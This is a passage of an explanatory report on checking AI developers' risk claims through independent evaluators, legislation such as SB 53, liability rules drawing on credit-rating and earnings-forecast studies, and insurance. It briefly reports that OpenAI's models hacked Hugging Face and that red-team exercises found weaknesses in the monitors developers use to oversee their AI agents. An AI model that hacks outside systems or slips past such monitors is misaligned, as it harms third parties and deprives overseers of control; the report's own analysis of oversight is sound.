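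Better access came with heavier redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

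Readers need to see the evidence to judge the evaluator. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that publishing evidence and methods makes it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly evaluators. Cotra, who works at METR, also thinks that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify. On this view, outsiders should spend less time checking companies' arguments and more time producing their own evidence.

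In 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and another did the same at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, another research group. Each exercise found several new weaknesses. A developer can confirm a weakness by reproducing it, so these findings depend less on the assessor's judgment than a rating of "low" risk does.

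METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also covers the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An assessor that applies the same standard to all four companies can notice if one judges itself more generously than the others do, as researchers did with banks by comparing their estimates for the same loan.

### Whether companies respond

In Gujarat, honest audits reduced pollution mainly where the state was likely to act on them. There is little public evidence that AI companies act on outside findings. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Harvard's Belfer Center, 2026) reviewed 449 outside evaluations published between March 2023 and August 2026 and classed 179 findings as significant risks. For 154 of these, or 86%, it found no specific and proportionate public response in which the company credited the finding.

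Companies may have responded more often than this suggests, because a developer that quietly fixed a problem, or announced a fix without saying who had found the flaw, would count as not having responded. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has quietly fixed a problem, which is a good reason to make companies reply in public. Governments did little more. The researchers found some policy response to 40 of 211 findings, and only one response involved binding action.

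### Asking a panel of experts

A panel of experts can provide an outside estimate of risk without needing anything from the developer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. It used three rounds of the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to famous colleagues.

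Experts divided their probability among five levels of harm for each risk. The top level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, more than $100bn in losses, or comparable damage to something such as democracy. If organisations carried on as they were, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level. The average estimate was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for developers or states racing each other. With practical safeguards in place, the panel still gave five risks more than a 10% chance and all 24 more than a 5% chance.

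These figures are hard to combine because the categories overlap. An AI-assisted biological attack, for example, could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. Treating the 24 risks as independent, each with a 5% chance, would give about a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years, even with the safeguards, but it would count some catastrophes twice. The definition also puts a $100bn loss in the same category as a million deaths, so two experts who gave the same figure may have imagined very different events.

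The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the panel's average opinion, so it may look more precise than it is. Surveying more experts would narrow it even if none of them knew anything new about AI. Saeri and colleagues likewise describe the figures as summaries of belief and not calibrated frequencies.

The panel has less reason than a developer to make any particular company look safe. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the analysis. Some panellists may work for organisations with an interest in the answers, and nobody paid them for accuracy.

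A panel like this cannot replace a review, because its members had not seen any company's internal records. They could not have known about the gap in Anthropic's filters, or noticed that a survey had counted a missing answer as a no. They also considered everything that developers, governments and criminals might do with AI, while Anthropic rates the danger from its own models. Anthropic could therefore call its own risk low, and the panel could put the world's at 21.5%, and both could be right.

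### What the rules require

Gujarat's new system assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund, had someone else repeat part of their work, and eventually paid them more for accuracy. Rules for AI have so far concentrated on giving assessors access to companies.

Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice are expected to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. A developer can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The developer appoints the evaluators, and the code includes none of Gujarat's four features. But the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. That could work as a back-check if the Commission used the power regularly, without waiting for signs of trouble.

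California's law, SB 53, follows a "trust but verify" approach that the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* first outlined. The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies get powers to verify what the companies say. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, gives advice on putting this approach into practice. Singer and colleagues think California will need more capacity for outside assessment to make it work.

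"Trust but verify" fits both of Gujarat's systems, since even the old one had a pollution board to verify the audits that factories arranged. How well verification works depends largely on who picks the assessors and whether anyone repeats some of their tests.

AB 1, the ASSURE Act, introduced in California on 7 December 2026, would add embedded evaluators and stronger enforcement to SB 53 and cover models trained with a tenth as much computing power as SB 53 requires, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026). Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill, and California's attorney general is a co-sponsor. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) also describes the bill as a way to place independent auditors inside companies.

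Embedding would legally require the access that Anthropic now offers METR voluntarily. It should help with problems like the miscounted survey answer, which METR learned about only because Anthropic described it in correspondence, since an embedded evaluator could read the answers directly. But the Gujarat study did not test access, as auditors there could already enter the factories. If developers choose and pay the embedded evaluators, the evaluators will have the same reason to please developers that Gujarat's auditors had to please the factories.

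Some features of the Gujarat scheme would be fairly easy to add. A regulator could draw each developer's evaluator at random from an approved list and pay the fees from a levy on all developers. For hacking exercises or checks of filters, a second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the tests, and bonuses for accuracy could depend on how closely the two sets of results matched. None of this would work well for an overall rating such as "low", which nobody can measure.

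### Too few assessors, and too many secrets

Random assignment requires a list of qualified evaluators, and there may not be enough of them. Barnes explains that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work for AI developers and compete with those companies on pay. People also change employers easily. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another works for the California government, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI. An evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer has a stake in pleasing it, even if their current employer takes no money from that developer.

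METR's $71m and the arrival of other assessors should help. Anthropic works with METR, Accenture and SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's models hacked in July. Even a list of three evaluators would help if one were chosen at random, because the developer could no longer pick the friendliest. The EU's exception for developers that cannot find an evaluator is more worrying, because it gives them little reason to help increase the number of evaluators.

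Developers can also object that every outsider with access is another way for secrets to leak. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run publicly available models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an opening METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, but it called the attacks near-misses and increased its spending on security.

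METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy that limit which staff can see what. Working on a developer's own computers, as the team at Anthropic does, probably reduces the risk of leaks further because fewer copies leave the company. It also lets the developer see what the assessors are looking at, which could be a problem if they are investigating the developer itself.

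### Working with the developer's permission

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Banks cannot dismiss these supervisors. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic could take away.

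METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to step aside. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally, but friendship can bias people who meet both conditions. In the E-Settle experiment, agents showed bias even though they were paid a flat fee and had only just met their clients.

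METR has been fairly modest about its role. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an earlier post, explained that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight. METR's record also gives some reason to trust it, since it has published criticism of Anthropic's evidence while Anthropic could still veto the reviews. This shows that Anthropic tolerated criticism of its arguments, but METR has not yet tested whether Anthropic would tolerate a finding that a profitable model was too dangerous to sell.

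A law could stop a developer from ending the arrangement after such a finding. Anthropic and other companies have pledged in a White House accord to work with independent evaluators, but a pledge is easier to abandon than a legal duty. A legal right to access would not remove the social ties, so a regulator would still need a second assessor, unconnected to the first or to the company, to repeat some of the work.

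## Liability, penalties and insurance

An outside assessor can show that a developer's risk estimate was wrong, but the developer loses little unless someone then makes it pay. Courts and regulators can hold it liable for the harm its model causes, regardless of what it reported, or fine it for misrepresenting the risk.

### Paying for harm and paying for a false statement

Suppose a developer believes its model has a 1% chance of causing $10bn of damage this year. If the law makes the developer pay for all the damage, its expected bill is $100m. This gives it a good reason to make the model safer and to check whether the 1% figure is right. But the expected bill is the same whether it reports a risk of 1% or zero, so if low figures attract customers, it will still report a low figure.

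This assumes *strict liability*, under which the developer pays even if it was careful. If victims must prove carelessness, the developer has a reason to report less, because they could use a published 1% estimate as evidence that it knew of the danger and released the model anyway. But reporting more could also help the developer, which might argue that customers had read the warning and accepted the risk.

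A penalty for false statements affects the report directly, but somebody has to prove the statement was false. For a probability, that usually means finding evidence that the developer believed something else, such as an internal forecast. California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The exception protects developers who made an honest mistake, and probably many whose bias is sincere.

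SB 53's maximum fine is $1m per violation. If the state catches half of all false reports, the expected fine is $500,000, which deters a false report only if the developer would gain less than that from it. In the earlier example, each percentage point of reported risk cost the developer $1bn. A developer that believed the risk was 2% would save $2bn by reporting zero, and the fine would have to exceed $4bn to deter it. The state might count several statements as separate violations, but even 100 violations would raise the expected fine to only $50m.

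A bigger flat fine would mainly deter developers that believe their risk is low. If reporting zero saves a developer $1bn when it believes the risk is 1% and $5bn when it believes the risk is 5%, an expected fine of $1.5bn deters only the first lie. To deter both, the fine has to grow with the size of the lie, or the state has to be better at catching big lies than small ones.

### Why one-sided penalties cause false alarms

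Victims and prosecutors will search a reassuring report for errors after a disaster, but hardly anyone will sue a developer for overestimating the risk after a year without one. If the law punishes only understatement, a developer can protect itself by overstating the risk.

Suppose a developer must forecast what percentage of dangerous requests its filters will miss. It thinks any figure from 0% to 4% is equally likely, so its honest forecast is 2%. It loses $1m of business for each point it reports, and pays a fine for each point by which the true figure exceeds the forecast. It should raise the forecast until another point would cost as much in lost business as it would save in expected fines.

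| Fine per point of understatement | Developer's best forecast |
|---|---|
| $1m or less | 0% |
| $2m | 2% |
| $4m | 3% |
| $10m | 3.6% |

Only the $2m fine produces an honest forecast. To choose it, the regulator would need to know how much business the developer loses per point, which was also the difficulty with Boutilier's compensation payments. A regulator that worries mostly about understatement will probably set the fine too high.

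Exaggerated warnings also tell readers less. Suppose 10 companies out of 100 are in financial trouble, and a credit rating agency downgrades exactly those 10. Investors can then treat a downgrade as proof of trouble. If fear of lawsuits leads the agency to downgrade 10 healthy companies too, a downgraded company has only a 50% chance of being in trouble, and investors should react less strongly. The 10 healthy companies then pay too much to borrow, and the 10 troubled ones pay too little.

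### Rating agencies after the Dodd-Frank Act

The US Congress made credit rating agencies easier to sue in July 2010, when it passed the Dodd-Frank Act in response to the financial crisis. Agencies had given high ratings to bundles of risky mortgages that later collapsed. They had usually argued in court that ratings were opinions, which the Constitution protects as free speech. Plaintiffs therefore had to prove that an agency knew a rating was false or recklessly ignored whether it was accurate. Under the Act, plaintiffs needed to show only that the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate properly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the agencies, also gained the power to suspend an agency's registration for a whole class of bonds if its ratings were inaccurate.

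*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) examines 26,625 rating announcements for the bonds of American nonfinancial companies between January 2006 and May 2012. Of these, 8,019 came after the Act. The paper counts a rating as a *false warning* if it was below investment grade and the bond did not default within a year.

| | Before the Act | After the Act |
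|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings that were false warnings | 44.8% | 39.2% |
| Average fall in bond price around a downgrade | 1.02% | 0.65% |
| Average fall in share price around a downgrade, relative to the market | 2.46% | 1.25% |

Investors reacted less to downgrades after the Act, as would be expected if they thought agencies were downgrading companies partly to protect themselves. The change in share price reactions was significant only at the 10% level. Reactions to upgrades did not change significantly.

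False warnings became less common in the raw figures because companies' finances improved as the economy recovered. To account for this, Dimitrov and colleagues compared companies with similar debts, size, share price volatility and other characteristics. Among such companies, the odds of a speculative rating were 1.19 times as high after the Act as before it, and the odds of a false warning were 1.84 times as high. The finding that false warnings increased therefore depends on whether the statistical model correctly allowed for the recovery.

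The pattern across industries also supports this explanation. Moody's and S&P have more future business to lose from a damaged reputation where they face little competition from Fitch, the third large agency. The odds of a false warning rose about eightfold in the industries where Fitch had the smallest market share, but only by a factor of 1.35 in the others, where the general level of ratings did not change significantly. If the agencies had simply become more pessimistic after the crisis, we would expect a more even change across industries. The effects also grew stronger as the bill came closer to passing.

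However, the study could measure the downside of extra caution much better than the benefit. No investment-grade bond in the sample defaulted within a year of its rating, so there were no missed warnings for the Act to prevent. Defaults were also rare among speculative bonds, so almost any speculative rating counted as a false warning.

Agencies may also become stricter after any downturn. Dimitrov and colleagues found lower ratings and more false warnings after the 2001 recession, nine years before the Act. But that change had no apparent link to the agencies' concern for their reputations, and shares reacted to downgrades about as strongly as before.

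### Did ratings get worse or better?

The answer depends partly on which years count as "before". The earlier period in the study by Dimitrov and colleagues included the financial crisis, when bond prices reacted most strongly to rating changes. *The Rules of the Rating Game* (Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, 2018) separated the crisis from the calmer years before it, and found that a downgrade of a non-financial company reduced its bond price by 0.70% on average before the crisis and 1.10% after the Act. For non-financial companies, the kind Dimitrov and colleagues studied, downgrades seem to have become more informative than before the crisis.

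Financial companies are harder to assess, and downgrades of their bonds became less informative. The average price fall after a downgrade shrank from 0.45% to 0.24%. Jankowitsch and colleagues also found that, after the Act, investors were more likely to expect upgrades before they were announced. They suggest that agencies had become reluctant to give good news because lawsuits over optimistic ratings were much more likely.

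This reluctance may have improved the upgrades. *The Effect of Changes in Legal Liability on Credit Rating Agencies' Reliance* (2022) found that agencies waited for more quarters of good financial results before upgrading a company, especially in industries with a high risk of lawsuits. Their upgrades were then less likely to be followed by a reversal or default. One-sided liability apparently made agencies check good news more carefully, but the Act had little influence on downgrades.

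*An empirical analysis of the effects of the Dodd–Frank Act on determinants* (Ahmed, Wang and Xu, 2024) also found that ratings improved after the Act, following companies' financial figures more closely and predicting defaults better. Francesca Toscano compared S&P, which charges the companies it rates, with Egan-Jones, which charges investors. According to the Mike Ilitch School of Business' *Francesca Toscano's article accepted for publication in corporate finance journal*, S&P's ratings were lower than Egan-Jones's after the Act, especially for companies that could bring in a lot of business. They were also less likely to need large changes or reversals, so some of the lower ratings may have corrected earlier inflated ratings.

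By contrast, *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (Johnson, Abbas and LaFontant, 2018) found that S&P's ratings of bonds issued by American states rose after the Act and that downgrades became rarer. This is weak evidence about liability, because the Act also required agencies to apply the same scale to every kind of debt. If agencies had previously judged states more harshly than companies, that rule alone could have raised the states' ratings. States are also among the safest borrowers, so an agency took little legal risk by rating them generously.

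The studies of company bonds suggest that agencies became more careful about giving good ratings, but their findings conflict on whether ratings as a whole became more or less useful. The Act applied to all the large agencies at once, during a recovery from a severe crisis, so there was no ordinary comparison group.

The legal threat also turned out to be small. Guo (2016), in *Credit Rating Agency Reform*, found only a handful of relevant lawsuits in the Act's first five years, and no decisions by federal trial courts. Either the agencies reacted to feared lawsuits that mostly never came, or something else caused much of the change.

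Another part of the Act made rating agencies liable as experts for any rating that appeared in the official documents for a new bond, so they refused to let issuers include their ratings. Dimitrov and colleagues describe how the market for bonds backed by loans and other assets froze and the SEC suspended the provision for those bonds. Partnoy (2017) argues in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* that the SEC thwarted Congress's intentions and that lawsuits have not held the agencies to account.

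Excessive caution by rating agencies can harm the companies they rate. Sharma, Adhikari and colleagues (2022) found in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd–Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk and Corporate Finance* that low-rated companies borrowed and invested less after the Act than similar unrated companies. They attribute this to fear of a further downgrade. Similarly, if AI developers exaggerated every danger to avoid lawsuits, customers might give up useful products or ignore the warnings.

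### When companies forecast their own results

Managers who forecast their own company's profits resemble AI developers more than rating agencies do. They know more than their readers, and the share price depends on what they say. American shareholders can sue them for misleading optimism or for failing to warn of bad news.

In 1999 a federal appeals court made such lawsuits harder to bring in California and eight other western states. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (Houston, Lin and colleagues) compared 467 companies in those states with 467 similar companies elsewhere. The two groups published profit forecasts about equally often before the ruling. Three years after it, the western companies averaged 2.5 forecasts a year and the others 3.5, according to the American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019).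 After a Supreme Court decision in 2007 made the rules more uniform, the western companies became more likely to publish forecasts again.

The effect was concentrated in forecasts of bad news. The threat of lawsuits had apparently led managers to reveal problems they would otherwise have kept quiet. *The Effect of Managerial Litigation Risk on Earnings Warnings* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern when American states passed laws that reduced managers' risk of being sued. Managers issued fewer warnings of large shortfalls but were as likely as before to announce unexpectedly high profits.

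Huang and colleagues also found that when these laws reduced the legal risk, managers published fewer forecasts about the near future and more about the distant future. This suggests that the threat of lawsuits encourages managers to admit to a bad quarter they can already see coming, but discourages them from forecasting things they can't yet know. Liability might therefore lead AI developers to report known failures of a model's filters, but make them less willing to publish estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

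Managers who have been through a lawsuit seem to become more pessimistic in public. Billings and colleagues (2021), in *Does litigation change managers' beliefs about the value of voluntarily disclosing bad news?*, studied 654 lawsuits over profit announcements between 2001 and 2015. After the lawsuits, the companies published fewer forecasts overall. They gave good news less often and later, and bad news more often and earlier. They also became more likely to report profits above what analysts expected, which the researchers see as a sign that managers were talking expectations down. That would mean managers were shading their forecasts downward rather than upward.

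These lawsuits changed behaviour even though they cost most companies little. Courts dismissed 53% of them, and the median settlement in the others was $9.5m. Managers probably suffered more from lost time and damaged reputations, since warnings increased mainly at companies whose lawsuits had attracted more press coverage. SB 53's fines may similarly deter shading that would gain a developer more than $500,000, if a public accusation would embarrass the developer or lead to other lawsuits.

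Liability can also deter companies from publishing forecasts. A company that sells shares to the public for the first time gets no special legal protection for its forecasts. Rose's *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor* explains that such companies publish no projections because the legal risk is too great. But a private company could also reach the stock market by merging with a *SPAC*, a listed shell company with money to invest, and the law did not exclude forecasts for these mergers from its protection. Companies that took this route did publish forecasts, and *Should SPAC Forecasts be Sacked?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021) found them too optimistic on average. The companies that forecast the fastest growth attracted small investors and later performed poorly.

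In 2024 the SEC gave IPOs and SPAC mergers the same liability for forecasts. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Pros and Cons of IPOs and SPAC Mergers* (2026) describes a simulation in which investors gained because the rule prevented a small number of weak mergers. The simulation doesn't show what the rule has actually done.

SB 53 requires the AI developers it covers to report, but their reports can be vague. If a prosecutor finds an internal estimate of 1%, a published figure of 0.1% looks false, while a published rating of "low" is hard to disprove. Developers can also surround a clear statement with so many cautious ones that readers overlook it. *Bogging Down Investors* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that companies' financial reports became easier to read when the risk of lawsuits fell, partly because companies worried less about including enough warnings. Stricter liability could therefore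 make risk reports less informative unless the law also specifies what developers must measure and how they must express it.

### Harm too large to pay for

A company is *judgment-proof* if it cannot pay for the harm it may cause. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100bn, but the developer can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $10bn. It would refuse to spend $20bn on a safeguard that removed the danger, even though the public would gain five times that amount. A rival worth $10bn that posed the same risk would spend no more than $100m.

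The same limit weakens the developer's reason to investigate. Once the possible damage exceeds everything it owns, learning that the damage would be ten times larger does not change its expected bill. Expecting a government rescue would weaken this incentive further.

Companies do seem to behave this way. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) cites strong evidence from studies of environmental damage. One of these, Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling companies, also found that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. In theory, a company close to bankruptcy might instead spend too much on safety, because the money would otherwise go to its victims. But Trout notes that this effect is weaker when an accident is unlikely, so it would do little to prevent catastrophes.

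Gabriel Weil's 2024 proposal would make AI developers pay some of the damages for a catastrophe before one happens. If a model caused a smaller harm through a fault that could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour, but Weil would remove that condition in these cases.

Suppose a fault in a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, for which nobody could collect damages. The expected harm is $100m. Suppose the fault also has a 10% chance of first causing a $5m accident. If the court adds $1bn in punitive damages after such an accident, the developer's expected punitive bill is 10% of $1bn, or $100m. The developer then has the same financial reason to fix the fault as it would if it could pay for the catastrophe.

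The punitive damages depend heavily on the court's estimate of a tiny probability. The court would award $100m if it put the chance of catastrophe at one in 100,000, and $10bn if it put the chance at one in 1,000. A court might take this probability from the developer's own risk report. That would give the developer another reason to understate the risk, since halving the reported figure would halve the damages.

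The punitive award in this example, at 200 times the ordinary damages, would also face a constitutional obstacle in the United States. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above nine times the ordinary damages would be lawful. Courts might make an exception for near-catastrophes, but developers would certainly challenge it.

The proposal also works less well as the danger grows. If the fault had a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the punitive award would have to be $1 trillion, and the developer would again be unable to pay. The proposal would miss any catastrophe that happened without a smaller accident first. A developer that faced a $1bn bill for a $5m accident would have a strong reason to settle with the victim privately, or to avoid finding out what its model had done.

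### Insurers as forecasters

Unlike the rating agencies after Dodd-Frank, an insurer in a competitive market loses money if its estimate of a risk is too low or too high. Suppose a developer wants insurance that would pay $1bn after an accident. An insurer that puts the chance of an accident at 1% a year must charge at least $10m a year to cover its expected payments. If it charges that and the chance is really 2%, it will lose $10m a year on average. If the chance is really 0.5%, a rival that knows this can charge $6m and take the customer.

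An insurance premium is a kind of risk estimate. Readers could not convert it directly into a probability, because it also covers the insurer's expenses and profit. But if premiums were published and one developer paid twice as much as another for the same cover, readers would learn something about their relative risk.

A developer that wants a lower premium has a reason to understate the risk to its insurer. In the example, persuading the insurer that the risk is 0.5% instead of 1% would save the developer about $5m a year. But after an accident, the insurer could avoid paying $1bn by proving that the developer had lied, so it would have a strong reason to investigate. If it found the lie more than half the time, lying would lose the developer more on average than it saved in premiums. However, if the accident would bankrupt the developer anyway, the threat of losing the payout wouldn't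 deter it from lying, because the insurer's refusal would harm the victims instead.

Insurers forecast rare disasters less reliably. An insurer that charged half the right price to cover a disaster with a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year would have about a 95% chance of going 50 years without a claim. During that time it would win customers from more careful competitors, and nobody could prove that its price was too low. If the disaster happened, the insurer might also be unable to pay.

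An insurer also gains little by publishing what it learns. It wants the developer to be honest with it, but after an accident it wants to pay victims as little as possible. Trout cites critics who have documented insurers encouraging customers to hide information or complete box-ticking exercises that protect them from liability. Insurance might therefore produce honest private estimates and less candid public reports.

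### When insurance has made things safer

Insurance can also make accidents more likely, because customers have less reason to be careful when somebody else will pay. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Insurers try to counter it by making customers pay part of each loss, adjusting premiums to each customer's behaviour, inspecting their work and refusing to cover unsafe practices. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if these efforts more than offset the moral hazard.

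Insurers can improve safety most where other incentives are weak. A company whose product hurts its customers may lose them, so it has a reason to be careful even without insurance. An oil spill or a nuclear accident mostly hurts people who were never customers. Trout therefore expects insurance to be most useful for catastrophes that harm outsiders, where companies are also most likely to be overconfident or unable to pay the full damages.

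Trout cites American car insurers as an example of success. They jointly fund a research institute that develops safety technology and publishes crash safety ratings for cars. A few large insurers could agree to share the cost much more easily than millions of drivers could, and fewer injuries meant fewer claims to pay. Car crashes are also common enough for insurers to learn which safety measures work. AI developers have not yet had a catastrophe that insurers could learn from.

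The law also limits what insurers can do. They pay only for harm that their customers are legally responsible for, so a developer with little liability has little reason to buy insurance. They also will not cover harm that a developer causes deliberately.

### What AI insurance covers

Some insurers have been withdrawing from AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An insurer that adds them to a company's general liability policy does not have to pay for certain injuries or losses that arise from generative AI. The withdrawal may reflect uncertainty about the size of the risk more than a belief that it is high, since insurers often refuse to cover risks they cannot estimate.

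Specialist insurers have started to fill part of the gap in AI coverage. In 2025, for example, Armilla began offering policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. This kind of insurance suits failures that testers can measure, such as a chatbot giving more wrong answers than it used to. Trout writes that insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks, the ones that matter most in developers' risk reports.

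A judgment-proof developer has little reason to insure itself against a disaster it could never pay for, so Trout recommends making such insurance compulsory. The law would encourage the largest developers to form one specialist insurer, ideally a *mutual*, which its customers own. This insurer would cover only catastrophes. Developers could not meet the requirement through a *captive*, an insurer that belongs to the company it insures. Trout thinks this is unlikely to happen unless governments intervene. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, though the company did not fund the research.

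In a mutual insurer, each developer would help pay for the others' disasters. This would give it a reason to check their risk estimates, and it would have the expertise to do so. But if the mutual were the only insurer, no rival could undercut it if it charged too much. The developers would also benefit if the public believed that AI was safe, so a regulator might have to require the mutual to publish its estimates.
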